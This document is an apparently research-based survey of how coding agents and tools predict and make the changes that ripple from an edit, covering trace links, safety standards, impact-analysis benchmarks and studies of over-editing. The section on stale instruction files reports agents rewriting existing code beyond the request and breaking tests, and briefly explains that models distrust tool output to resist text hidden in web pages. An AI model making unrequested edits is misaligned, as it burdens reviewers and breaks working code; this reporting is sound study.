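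A copy of the repository with a single commit prevents the agent from finding the real fix in later commits. Removing only the later commits would give the same protection. Researchers could then run the same agent on the same issues with and without the earlier commits, and measure how much the history adds to what the agent finds by reading the code.

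## Links between code, requirements, tests and documentation

Searching the shop's past commits turns up the free-shipping threshold, but not the documentation page, the migration script or the weak test. These three are connected to `order_total` only by their meaning, so a search will miss them unless somebody has written the connection down or the searcher can infer it. Software engineers call such a connection between different kinds of artefact a trace link. For example, a trace link can join a requirement, which is a statement of what the program should do, usually in ordinary language, to the code that meets it.

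Suppose the shop has the requirement "An order ships free if its total is at least 50 euros", and someone has linked it to `shipping_rule` and to the threshold in the settings file. An agent that changes `order_total` can follow the call to `shipping_rule`, then one trace link to the requirement and another to the threshold. It also learns from the requirement that the threshold is in euros, which isn't given in the settings file.

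Trace links connect texts that people wrote in different languages for different readers. A manager wrote the requirement for colleagues, a programmer wrote `shipping_rule` for a computer to run, and the documentation page is for programmers who may never read the requirement or the code. The program runs without the links, so nothing fails when one is missing or wrong. The migration script doesn't exist yet, so nothing can link to it. But if the shop also required all stored orders to use the same unit, an agent could find that no code was linked to that requirement, which might mean that somebody still had to write it.

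In 1994, Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein published *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem*, an extensive study of industrial practitioners that *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) calls seminal. They found that the field had no common definition of traceability and proposed defining it as "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement" both forwards and backwards, from its origins to its use and later refinement (quoted in *Advancing Trace Recovery Evaluation*, 2016).

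Gotel and Finkelstein divided a requirement's life into two parts. The earlier part covers where the requirement came from, and the later part runs from the written requirement to the design, code and tests. They attributed most of the practitioners' problems to poor records of the earlier part. To convert the shop's threshold to cents, an agent needs only the records of the later part. If the shop moved to another currency, the agent would also need to know why somebody chose 50. The code would look the same whether 50 was a round number for an advertisement or the point at which the profit on an order covers the postage.

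### Recovering links from shared words

Most projects record few of these links, so researchers have tried to recover them from the text of the code and documents. Antoniol, Canfora and colleagues (2002), in *Recovering Traceability Links between Code and Documentation*, used methods from information retrieval, the field behind search engines. They assumed that programmers choose meaningful names, so a function that handles shipping probably contains the word "shipping". They tested two retrieval models, including one that represents texts as vectors, by tracing C++ code to manual pages and Java code to requirements.

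To recover links for the free-shipping requirement, a simple tool counts how often certain words appear in it and in each file. Here "ship" also covers "ships" and "shipping". Each row of counts is a vector:

| Text | order | total | ship | free | invoice | email | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Shipping code | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
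| Checkout page | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Invoice code | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Settings file | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.21 |

The last column is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two texts use the words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. To compute it, the tool multiplies the two counts for each word, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For the shipping code, the sum is 8. The vectors have lengths of 2 (the square root of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) and about 4.24 (the square root of 4 + 4 + 9 + 1), so the similarity is 8/(2 × 4.24), or about 0.94.

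The tool ranks the files and applies a cut-off, say 0.5, which leaves the shipping code and the checkout page. A programmer checks both, accepts the shipping code and rejects the checkout page, which displays the total but doesn't decide who pays postage. The settings file should be linked too, but it ranks last because most of it concerns other matters. A cut-off of 0.2 would include it, along with the invoice code. In a project with hundreds of files, a cut-off that low could produce a very long list for the programmer to check.

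### What language models changed

Counting words fails when the requirement and the code use different words, which *Synergistic Enhancement of Requirement-to-Code Traceability* (2025) calls the vocabulary mismatch problem. Earlier neural networks could learn that different words are related, but they needed many correct links as training examples, which companies often find too expensive to create and maintain by hand. Large language models can judge a possible link with few examples or none.

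The tool LiSSA (Fuchß and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ranking step but uses vectors from a neural network, which can place texts with similar meanings close together. It retrieves the most similar files for each requirement, then asks a language model about each file separately to decide whether it is linked to the requirement. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) compares LiSSA with two methods that give the model every code file at once. In the simpler one, a single model picks the linked files. In the other, one model argues for including files, a second argues against, and a third decides.

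The team used three Java projects, from tourism, healthcare and aerospace, with 987 known links among 46,822 possible requirement-file pairs. They tried a cautious prompt and a broad one, in which they told the model to prefer a wrong link to a missed one. The table gives averages over the three projects. F2 is a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall.

| Method | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F2 |
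|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA with GPT-4o | Cautious | 27.8% | 51.0% | 43.5% |
| LiSSA with GPT-5 | Cautious | 43.6% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| LiSSA with GPT-5 | Broad | 30.2% | 55.1% | 46.6% |
| All files, GPT-5 | Cautious | 43.5% | 50.4% | 46.8% |
| All files, GPT-5 | Broad | 17.8% | 80.9% | 46.3% |
| Debate, GPT-5 | Cautious | 35.8% | 60.2% | 50.8% |
| Debate, GPT-5 | Broad | 24.5% | 71.0% | 49.5% |

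However good its model is, LiSSA can't recover a link if the right file is missing from the 20 it retrieves, which was the case for 411 of the 987 links. Reading all the files removes this limit, and with the broad prompt it raised recall to 80.9 percent. But F2 was about the same as LiSSA's with that prompt, because the extra links came with so many wrong ones. Over the three projects, the single model proposed 4,759 links, of which 3,971 were wrong. A person checking them would still look at only about a tenth as many pairs as without the tool.

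One of the tourism project's requirements describes how a tourist leaves feedback about a site. It is linked to six files, but methods like LiSSA find only the two whose wording resembles the requirement. The other four are connected to those two in the code, so an agent could find one file by its wording and follow structural dependencies to the rest. Ali and colleagues tried a related approach that combines text retrieval with a graph of the artefacts' structure, according to *Natural Language-Programming Language Software Traceability Link Recovery Needs More than Textual Similarity* (2025).

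The tests used the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and newer models may do better. They covered only links from requirements to code, so they don't measure whether a model would connect `order_total` to its documentation page or notice that a weak test needs a stricter check.

### Why links decay

Suppose a programmer splits the shipping code into two files and forgets to update the trace link. The link now points to a file that no longer exists, or to the half that doesn't contain the rule. Banerjee and colleagues note that developers often postpone or skip these updates, and that code written by AI typically has no explicit links to the requirements or prompts behind it.

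A link can also point to the right place while the text there is out of date. UL's *Automotive Spice Pocket Guide* (2024), which covers a framework for assessing how car suppliers develop their products, asks for links in both directions because they help with impact analysis. It also warns that linked information isn't necessarily consistent. If the shop changes its code to cents and leaves the documentation page alone, the link between them is still correct but the page is wrong.

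The person who maintains a link is often not the one who benefits. A programmer who edits the shipping code today might spend ten minutes updating the links and save an afternoon for a colleague who changes the totals next year. Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed (2015) had 71 people make changes to code, and those who could use trace links finished 24 percent faster and produced solutions that were 50 percent more correct. These results don't account for the effort of keeping the links accurate for years.

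*ReqToCode* (2026) points out that all recovery methods, from word counts to language models, work retrospectively. The links they recover can become wrong within months as the code changes. An agent could avoid this by recovering links just before each change, which would also leave no stored links to maintain. But every recovery would be subject to the error rates above, whereas once a programmer confirms a link, nobody else needs to check it until the code changes again.

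### What safety standards require

In some industries, a company can't leave this work to whoever has time for it. DO-178C is the aviation industry's guidance for aircraft software. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, recognises DO-178C as one acceptable way to show that software meets the safety regulations. The circular isn't a regulation, but a company that chooses this way has to follow the circular in all applicable respects.

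The circular calls for a change impact analysis when a company modifies software approved under an earlier version of DO-178. The company has to determine how far the modifications extend, what they affect, and what it must verify to show that the software still performs its intended function. It then does that verification and summarises the analysis in its certification documents.

The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), which companies don't have to follow, recommends that a change impact analysis consider the requirements, design and code that a change affects, as well as those that were modified. The analysis should also cover development tools, the processor, and configuration data, "especially when activating or deactivating functions". Knight Capital's reused flag was that kind of change, although airborne software rules don't apply to trading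 software.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has a clause on change management in its eighth part, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018). The clause covers planning and change requests, then analysing and evaluating each request, and finally implementing and documenting the change. According to *Change Management with Impact Analysis During Safety-Critical IP and SoC Development*, a paper from the chip-design software maker Synopsys, engineers who modify or reuse an existing element must analyse whether it complies with the safety requirements. A revised draft of the eighth part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), reached the voting stage in October 2026.

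ISO 26262 is adapted from IEC 61508, a more general standard for electronic safety systems. Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues found in *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?* that IEC 61508 and several similar standards require an impact analysis but don't explain how to do one. Their procedure starts with trace links, which lead to the code, user documentation, tests and earlier safety analyses that need to change. Without such links, they write, the analysis is "extremely difficult and costly". They also know of products that reached the market months or even years late because the report on the analysis was inadequate.

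Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source software project for cars, publishes an *Impact Analysis Template* that tells developers to use existing links to list everything a change request affects. Its *Process Requirements* specify which links to follow and in which direction. They exempt links between tests and what they verify, because affected tests should fail after the change and the automated test run will find them. The run would catch the shop's test that expects 12.50 but miss the one that only checks whether the total is above zero. A developer would find that test by following the link.

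### When the next agent reads the old text

Outdated documentation can now mislead coding agents as well as people, who might notice that a page looks old. Agents read some documentation before every task. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md, and Codex loads AGENTS.md. Developers use these instruction files to describe how the project works and which conventions to follow, so a change to the code can make the files wrong.

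Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested what agents do in that case. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might ask for progress messages with `print` while the code used Python's logging tools. Each project came with a feature request that didn't mention conventions, and adding the feature required four or five choices between the file's way and the code's way. Each of the 16 kinds of choice appeared in both directions across the projects, so an agent's own preference for `print` or logging could not explain the result.

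Claude Code (with Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Sol) worked on every project twice with an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file and twice without it, for a total of 320 runs. The sentence instructed the agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" if documentation and code disagreed, and to report each inconsistency.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
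|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code, both agents | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Codex | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that passed all tests | 89.4% | 100% |

Without the sentence, 90.1 percent of the choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code followed the file even though it pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs. In one reply, it listed the existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 replies. It converted existing code to the file's conventions in 20 runs, which broke the project's own tests in 17 of them. All of Claude Code's runs passed the tests, so a team relying on test results would not have noticed that the new code was inconsistent with the old.

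Xu and Wu's explanation is that the instruction file reaches the model as an instruction, while the code reaches it as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The effect of the added sentence fits this explanation, because that sentence also arrives as an instruction, but it fits a simpler one too. A team may write down a new convention before converting the old code, and the file didn't indicate whether it was older or newer than the code. An agent that assumed the file was newer would have behaved much the same way.

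This also limits the remedy. In all 40 projects, the file was out of date. If a team has just decided to move from `print` to logging, the same sentence would lead agents to keep using `print`. An agent with access to the commit history could check whether the file or the code changed last.

Outdated instruction files are common outside the experiment. Xu and Wu cite a check of 356 public repositories by Treude and Baltes, in which 23 percent had instruction files referring to code that no longer existed. They also found that an AGENTS.md file in Codex's own repository had contained an instruction to update a deleted document for 24 days.

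An agent might switch `order_total` to cents without updating the shop's instruction file, which says that amounts are in euros with decimals. The next agent may then write a discount function that subtracts 5 from a total, intending to take off five euros but taking off only five cents. Xu and Wu report that Mohammadi and colleagues saw a similar mistake, in which agents followed an old rule to store money as decimal fractions although the code used whole cents. In Xu and Wu's own experiment, Claude Code followed the instruction file less than half the time for two kinds of choice, one of which was money.

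With the sentence, both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs, and a team can use those reports to correct the file. But the reports come during a later task, when an agent happens to read both the old text and the code that contradicts it. The agent that made the original change was better placed to update the file, because it had access to the earlier code.

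## What counts as a change that had to be made

When an agent switches `order_total` to cents, whether it must also update the shop's instruction file depends on how necessary changes are identified. The shop's tests pass with or without the update. A programmer who knows that other agents read the file would call the update necessary. But if the shop's programmers had made the same switch and forgotten the file, anyone who used their commit as a guide would consider the update unnecessary.

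These answers rest on three definitions of a necessary change:

- By the record, a change was necessary if the developers made it in the real commit.
- By judgement, it was necessary if experts think it follows from the seed.
- By a check, it was necessary if undoing it makes a test or some other check fail.

### One request, two designs

Suppose the shop's programmers ask an agent to calculate totals in whole cents, but don't specify which function should return them. The agent could change `order_total` and update its callers. It could also move the calculation into a new function, `order_total_cents`, and turn `order_total` into a compatibility wrapper, a short function that calls the new one and divides the result by 100. Existing callers would still receive 12.50, so they wouldn't have to change. A wrapper is often safer when the agent can't update some callers, such as the shop's phone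 app.

Suppose the developers' real commit updated the callers, but the agent writes the wrapper instead. If we score the agent against that commit, it missed every caller, so its recall for them is zero even though the shop works.

Which other changes are required depends on the seed. If the seed makes `order_total` return cents, its callers have to change too. If the seed instead moves the calculation into `order_total_cents`, `order_total` has to become a wrapper and its callers can stay as they are. Once the seed is fixed, experts can get close to a single answer about what else must change, but they have to label each design separately.

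A researcher can check whether an edit was needed without a reference solution, by undoing the edit and seeing whether a test fails. With the first design, the researcher would restore the old invoice code and run the invoice tests. With the second, they would undo the wrapper and run the test that expects 12.50. This method can reveal unneeded edits but not missing ones, such as a migration script that nobody wrote, because there is nothing to undo. It also depends on what the tests cover. If no test covers shipping, the check would classify the new free-shipping threshold as unneeded.

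### Finding the seed in an old commit

Researchers mostly rely on records of past changes, because version histories already contain them. According to Yan, Cooper and colleagues (2024), the more common kind of benchmark treats everything that changed in a commit as affected by everything else that changed in it. This is inaccurate for tangled commits, which combine unrelated work.

To separate bug fixes from other changes in the same commit, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020), in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, recruited researchers to label 289,904 changed lines from 3,498 bug-fixing commits. Four people labelled each line, and at least three had to agree. They estimate that 17 to 32 percent of the changes fixed the bug. Much of the rest updated tests and documentation, so it may well belong to the impact set. In production code, which excludes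 tests, 66 to 87 percent of the changes fixed the bug. The labellers actively disagreed about roughly 11 percent of the lines.

Yan and colleagues built the ALEXANDRIA dataset from these labels. For 910 commits from 25 Java projects, it lists the methods in which at least one line contributed to the fix. If they had used the original tangled commits, 856 of their 4,655 test questions (18 percent) would have had the wrong answer.

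ALEXANDRIA doesn't identify the seed. To test their prediction tool, ATHENA, Yan and colleagues used each changed method as the seed in turn and counted the others as its impact set, which gave 4,405 questions. This procedure ignores the direction of impact. If a commit had changed `order_total`, the checkout page and the invoice code, one question would have the invoice code as its seed and `order_total` in its impact set, even though editing the invoice code is no reason to change how the shop calculates totals.

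The procedure also gives large commits more weight. A commit with two changed methods yields two questions with one answer each, while a commit with 100 yields 100 questions with 99 answers each. As a result, the average impact set in ALEXANDRIA has 15.1 methods, even though the average commit has only 4.8 changed methods, or 3.8 besides the one in the question.

Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *From Seed to Scope*, tested their tool RIPPLE on 100 of these commits. As the seed for each, they chose the method with the most direct or indirect links to the other changed methods, counting both calls and membership of the same class. This assumes that a change starts at the best-connected point, which isn't always true. One of their examples is a crash in Apache Ivy, a tool that manages the libraries a program depends on. Based on the developers' discussion, they place the seed in a method called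 `computeConflicts`, but they note that no direct or indirect link leads from it to the rest of the impact set. Under their selection rule, any changed method with a link to even one other would rank above it.

The rule may also make the test easier for tools that follow links, since it selects seeds with many links to the right answers. Yadavally and Nguyen address another weakness of the record. They argue that the same seed can have different impact sets depending on the purpose of the change, so they give their tool the bug report as well as the seed.

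The alternative is to have people identify the seeds. Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2025) did this for 40 commits from ALEXANDRIA in *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis*. Two of them labelled every commit independently, then discussed the results until they agreed. They often misinterpreted what a seed was at first, so they defined it as a primary logical change that triggers the remaining changes.

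In one example from Stengg and colleagues, a developer changed a counter from an ordinary whole number to an `AtomicInteger`, which several parts of a program can safely update at the same time. Code has to create an `AtomicInteger` before it can be used, so the developer also edited the constructor, which sets up new objects. Stengg and colleagues labelled the counter as the seed and the constructor as impacted. But the developer could have created the `AtomicInteger` in the line that declares the counter and left the constructor alone. So even when the seed is known, a developer may still have a choice about what else to edit.

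### How often three experts agreed

Stengg and colleagues drew their larger dataset, CONSTANTINOPLE, from 263 bug-fixing commits. Its 1,931 items are 498 seeds, 1,327 impacted changes and 106 items unrelated to the bug. A change counted as a seed only if it directly addressed the bug report. Unlike ALEXANDRIA, the dataset includes classes, fields (the variables that belong to a class) and newly added methods, and a commit can have several seeds.

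Three people did the labelling. They practised on 20 commits, and then each labelled the same 100. To compare their answers, the team used Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one labeller marks the checkout page, the invoice code and the shipping rule as impacted, and another marks the checkout page, the invoice code and the loyalty function. Together they marked four items and agreed on two, so the overlap is 0.5.

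Pairs of labellers overlapped by 56 percent on average, with 50 percent for seeds, 51 percent for impacted changes and 67 percent for unrelated ones. All three pairs fell between 52 and 60 percent, so the disagreement did not come from one unusual labeller.

Overlap is a stricter measure than F1. In the example, two of the three items on each list match, so scoring one labeller against the other gives an F1 of 0.67. In general, F1 = 2J/(1 + J), where J is the overlap, so an overlap of 0.51 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.68. If 0.51 is the average overlap over many commits, the average F1 could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.68. It would be 0.51 if two labellers agreed completely on 51 of 100 commits and not at all on the other 49, and 0.68 if they agreed equally well on all of them.

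A tool could score above 0.68 on this dataset, because it could match the final labels better than one person's first attempt matches another's. For the shared commits, the labellers chose the final labels by majority vote and discussed strong disagreements.

More importantly, a tool has an easier task than the labellers did. They struggled most to tell seeds from impacted changes, but a tool receives the seeds as input. Of the 1,433 changed items that are not seeds, 93 percent are impacted. A tool that knew what the developers had changed could therefore reach an F1 of about 0.96 over the whole dataset by listing everything except the seeds, without judging any item. The hard part is working out what the developers changed. Existing tools reach an average F1 of about a third at best, so disagreement between labellers explains little of what the tools miss.

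The labels are still uncertain. After the shared commits, each person labelled a different set of 100, so nobody measured whether agreement improved. The sample did allow one accidental test of consistency, because for 27 bug reports it contained two or more commits with the same changes, or with one commit's changes included in another's. The labels for the shared changes were identical in 18 cases, partly the same in four and different in five.

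The labellers also judged only what the developers had changed, so CONSTANTINOPLE is missing any change the developers forgot. It also covers only production Java code. If the shop were a Java project, the dataset would include only the two callers out of the eight changes that must follow the switch to cents.

### Edits that nobody needed

An agent can also change too much. An unneeded edit takes up reviewers' time and may break working code. The size of a patch (the full set of edits an agent submits) is a poor guide on its own to whether the agent changed too much, because a large patch may contain only necessary edits.

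*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) applied the third definition to 7,660 successful runs by 18 language models, all using the same agent, GitHub Copilot CLI. Most of the runs (6,728) came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python programming tasks. The other 932 came from DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

The team divided each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. They restored one block at a time to its original state and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, the block counted as unneeded. Suppose a function crashes when it receives an empty date. An agent fixes the crash, but it also adds an extra check, adds a debugging message and renames a variable, each in a separate block. Only undoing the fix makes the tests fail, so one of the four blocks was needed.

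Testing blocks one at a time can count too few of them as needed, or too many. If an agent guards against the same crash in two places, removing either guard alone causes no failure, so both count as unneeded even though one of them has to stay. If an agent renames the loyalty function for no reason and updates the code that calls it, undoing either edit alone breaks the program, so both count as needed.

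On SWE-bench Verified, the average share of a patch's code blocks that were needed was 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers. On DeepSWE, it was 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers. These averages are high partly because many patches contain a single code block, which automatically counts as needed. Among SWE-bench Verified patches with more than one block, the averages were about 0.75 for agents and 0.73 for developers.

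On SWE-bench Verified, 11 of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers did, and three versions of Gemini Flash left significantly more.

The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers' source patch, but that patch doesn't include the developers' tests. Outside test files, the ratio was 1.09. Goel and colleagues couldn't grade the agents' test edits on SWE-bench Verified because the benchmark resets the test files before running the tests. Some of those edits may have correctly handled ripple effects, such as by updating a test that expected the old behaviour.

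Tests also miss things. By the tests alone, a third of the developers' code blocks on SWE-bench Verified were unneeded. Goel and colleagues therefore had a language model write small scripts that ran the program with and without each apparently unneeded block, and also ran the developers' version. Removing the block changed the program's behaviour in 89 percent of the agents' cases. They then calculated the average shares again under two broader definitions:

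| A code block counts as needed if | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| undoing it makes a task test fail | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| undoing it makes a test fail, or removes behaviour that the developers' version also has | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| undoing it makes a test fail or changes behaviour in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 |

The agents are slightly ahead by the first definition, behind by the second and slightly ahead again by the third. The second definition uses the record again, which favours developers. Any behaviour in the developers' patch automatically matches the developers' version, so it counts as needed even if nobody asked for it, while behaviour that an agent adds does not automatically count. The third definition treats both sides alike, but it counts any change that has an effect as needed, even if nobody requested it. In 45 percent of the cases the team examined, the developers' version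 behaved like the agent's program with the block removed, which suggests that the agent had added something nobody requested.

Goel and colleagues also tested whether agents could find their own unneeded edits. They showed each finished patch to the model that wrote it, or to a closely related model, and asked it to justify each code block and drop any it couldn't justify. By the second definition, 66 percent of the blocks the models dropped were unneeded, but the models dropped only 36 percent of all the unneeded blocks. The deletions broke 1.8 percent of the retested patches.

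The team found more unneeded code with automatic pruning, which removed each block that neither the agent's own tests nor the project's existing tests required. Pruning removed 67 percent of the unneeded code in the 2,495 patches where it could run. But only 46 percent of what it removed was unneeded, and 11 percent of the patches no longer solved the task. Most of the wrongly removed code produced behaviour that neither set of tests covered. Such a tool would therefore undo edits for ripple effects that no test catches, like the shop's threshold.

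### The developers' commit as an answer key

Researchers who measure completeness against the developers' commit assume that the developers changed everything that had to change, because they knew the program and had to live with the result. They also assume that the developers changed nothing else, because they had no reason to do extra work, and that any other sound solution would change the same places. If all three assumptions hold, an agent's work is complete exactly when its edits match the commit.

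If an agent makes every edit in the commit, its change is complete as long as the developers' change was, so this conclusion depends only on the first premise. A researcher needs all three premises to conclude that an agent missed something because its edits differ from the commit's.

The first premise is false whenever developers forget something, as when a Mozilla developer limited font sizes for one toolkit but not for Xlib. A fix can also take several commits. About 17 percent of the bug reports that Stengg and colleagues linked to ALEXANDRIA's commits had more than one commit. Researchers could combine all the commits that mention the same report, which would recover omissions that somebody noticed and repaired under that report. But an agent that found any other omission would still lose precision.

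Tangled commits contradict the second premise. Untangling them by hand helps a great deal, but 106 of the items in CONSTANTINOPLE were unrelated to the bug even though the commits came from an untangled collection. Experts also can't always agree on which changes belong together.

The wrapper is a counterexample to the third premise. Researchers can rule out most other designs by showing the tool the developers' seed. This works well for tests of prediction, although the `AtomicInteger` example shows that some choice can remain. It doesn't help when an agent starts from a request, because the agent writes its own seed and may choose a different design from the developers'.

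Matching the commit is therefore fairly good evidence that an agent made every necessary change, but a mismatch is weak evidence that it missed one, because it may have solved the problem another way. Someone has to read the agent's edits to find out. An answer key could reduce this work by listing conditions the code must meet instead of places to edit. In the shop example, one condition would be that the total and the threshold are in the same unit when `shipping_rule` compares them. An edit to either the settings file or the shipping rule would meet it.

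## Predicting the affected code before editing

Researchers can test whether a language model anticipates ripple effects by showing it the developers' seed and asking what else must change. Stengg and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 in December 2025 and with a tool called katIA in 2026, and Yadavally and Nguyen tried it with their tool RIPPLE. Fattha and colleagues instead gave agents a description of a problem and asked them to name every file that the fix would change.

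| Test | Starting point | Model | View of the code | What to name | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on its own | Seeds | GPT-5 | Web pages of the repository | Methods, fields and classes | 0 (median) |
| RIPPLE | Seed and bug report | GPT-4o | Names and summaries of selected methods | Methods | 0.25 (average) |
| katIA | Seeds and bug report | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Names of the seeds' direct neighbours | Methods, fields and classes | 0.29 (average) |
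| Codex | Issue | GPT-6.1-Terra | Whole repository, over many steps | Source files | 0.75 (pooled) |

The last column isn't a ranking, because the tests differ in much more than the model.

### GPT-5 with a link and a list of names

Stengg and colleagues tested GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini on the 40 commits in which two of the researchers had labelled the seeds. In the first round, each prompt contained the full names of the seeds and a link to the project on GitHub as it was before the commit. For the shop, this would mean telling the model that `order_total` has changed, but not how. Its callers must change if the function now returns cents, but not if it only runs faster. In the second round, the prompts also contained each seed's diff, the lines the developers removed and added.

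Both models had a median F1 of 0 in both rounds, so they named nothing correctly for at least half the commits. GPT-5's upper quartile, the score its best quarter of commits reached or exceeded, rose from 0.22 to 0.40 when it could see the diffs. GPT-5-mini's rose from 0 to 0.04. Seeing the diffs seems to help, but 40 commits is a small sample, and the team had not yet repeated the runs to see how much the answers vary.

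Both models could only look up pages on GitHub with a web search tool, and had no copy of the repository in which to search for every use of a name. According to the logs, GPT-5 opened at least one of the project's folders for nearly every commit. GPT-5-mini opened none for 22 of the 40 commits in the second round, so it was largely guessing. Neither model looked up the commit that contained the answer.

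The scoring was strict too, counting an answer only if its full name matched exactly. If the seed had led the developers to rename something, the models had to give the new name. For example, if the shop's developers renamed a field from `total` to `total_cents`, a model that answered `total_in_cents` would have found the right place but been scored as having one false positive and one miss.

### How RIPPLE chooses among candidates

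ATHENA, the tool that Yan and colleagues tested on ALEXANDRIA, ranks methods by how likely a seed is to affect them. It combines links in the code with a neural network's estimate of which methods are related in meaning. It doesn't use the bug report, so a given seed always produces the same ranking, whatever change the developer intends.

RIPPLE does use the bug report. It works in two phases, the first to find candidates and the second to choose among them:

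1. RIPPLE looks up the last 100 commits that changed the seed's file and collects every method that changed in them.
2. It adds methods connected to these by short chains of calls, and all other methods in the same classes.
3. It splits the result into clusters, so that calls or shared classes link the methods within a cluster but not those in different clusters.
4. In the second phase, a language model reads the bug report and the seed's code and writes a plan of the changes needed.
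5. A model then reads the plan and one cluster at a time. It sees the name of each method and a summary of one or two lines, and it picks the methods that must change.
6. RIPPLE repeats step 5 several times for each cluster and keeps only the methods that the model picked every time.

Yadavally and Nguyen tested RIPPLE on 100 commits and compared it with simpler methods. They calculated precision, recall and F1 for each commit and then averaged each measure across commits, which is why the average F1 is lower than the harmonic mean of the average precision and recall.

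| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past commits only | 0.049 | 0.171 | 0.052 |
| Calls and shared classes only | 0.076 | 0.647 | 0.111 |
| Shared words only | 0.119 | 0.252 | 0.131 |
| ATHENA | 0.180 | 0.312 | 0.179 |
| RIPPLE's first phase | 0.063 | 0.768 | 0.096 |
| RIPPLE without the plan | 0.146 | 0.315 | 0.172 |
| RIPPLE | 0.282 | 0.363 | 0.250 |

The first phase excludes 86 percent of a project's methods on average, yet the remaining list contains 77 percent of the impact set. In the second phase, the model removes most of the wrong candidates but also about half of the right ones, which lowers recall to 36 percent. Part of this drop in recall comes from step 6. When Yadavally and Nguyen kept every method that the model picked at least once, recall rose to 51 percent and precision fell to 17.5 percent.

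The short summaries may explain some of the rest. A summary of `shipping_rule` might read "Decides whether an order ships free". That describes the function well but leaves out that it compares the total with a number in euros. A person would also have trouble choosing the right methods from a list of such summaries.

RIPPLE found no affected method in 31 of the 100 commits. In about half of these failures, the affected methods had a common purpose but no link in the code. For example, one bug report described Apache Ivy leaving files open after reading them. The model correctly planned to check other methods that read files, but in the next step it did not identify all the affected places in a related class.

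The sample makes RIPPLE look slightly better than it would on ordinary commits. Half of the 100 sampled commits changed more than five methods, compared with 15 percent of all available commits. RIPPLE's F1 was 0.29 on these larger commits and 0.21 on the smaller ones. Weighting the two groups by their share of the available commits would give an average of about 0.22.

The choice of seed also matters. Yadavally and Nguyen also chose seeds by matching names in the bug report to the changed methods. F1 was 0.34 when the report named a changed method. When it named neither a changed method nor its class, they picked a seed at random, and F1 was 0.13. But a report that names the right method also gives the model more information, so these figures don't separate the effect of a good seed from that of a good report.

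### katIA and the seeds that people labelled

Stengg and colleagues tested katIA on CONSTANTINOPLE, where people had chosen the seeds. katIA first uses static analysis, which reads the code without running it, to list each seed's direct neighbours. A method's neighbours are its callers and the methods it calls. A field's neighbours are the methods that read or write it. A class's neighbours are the classes it uses, extends or implements, and the classes that use, extend or implement it.

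On average, this list contained only 23.5 percent of the impact set, compared with 64.7 percent for Yadavally and Nguyen's list of calls and shared classes. Their list was longer because it included every method in the seed's class. CONSTANTINOPLE also includes methods that the developers added, which no analysis of the old code can find. Some of the difference may also come from Yadavally and Nguyen's way of choosing seeds, which favours methods with many links to the right answers, but nobody has tested how much.

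katIA then gives a language model the list, the seeds and the bug report. In the simpler version, the model edits the list in response to a single prompt. The other version divides the work among three "agents". The first weighs the evidence for each item and looks for missing ones, the second edits the list, and the third puts it into the required format. None of them can open a file or run a command, so they are not coding agents.

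| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with looser matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis alone | 0.158 | 0.235 | 0.146 | 0.156 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, one prompt | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.158 | 0.185 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one prompt | 0.319 | 0.231 | 0.224 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 Coder Plus, one prompt | 0.322 | 0.286 | 0.252 | 0.285 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, three agents | 0.329 | 0.338 | 0.291 | 0.333 |

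The first three columns of figures are based on matching the full name. The looser matching compares only the class and item name, similar to Yadavally and Nguyen's approach. The best version of katIA scores four percentage points higher with the looser matching, so wrong details in names explain only a small part of what it misses.

With three agents, katIA's recall was about ten percentage points higher than the static analysis's, so the model must have named affected code that was not on the list it received. It could have worked out these names from the seeds and the bug report, or remembered them, since the projects are public and may have been in its training data. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

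The comparison also can't show that dividing the work is what helped, as Stengg and colleagues acknowledge. Three calls allow more reasoning than one. The three-agent version took a median of 11 seconds and cost about 0.6 US cents per commit, far less time and money than a coding agent spends exploring a repository.

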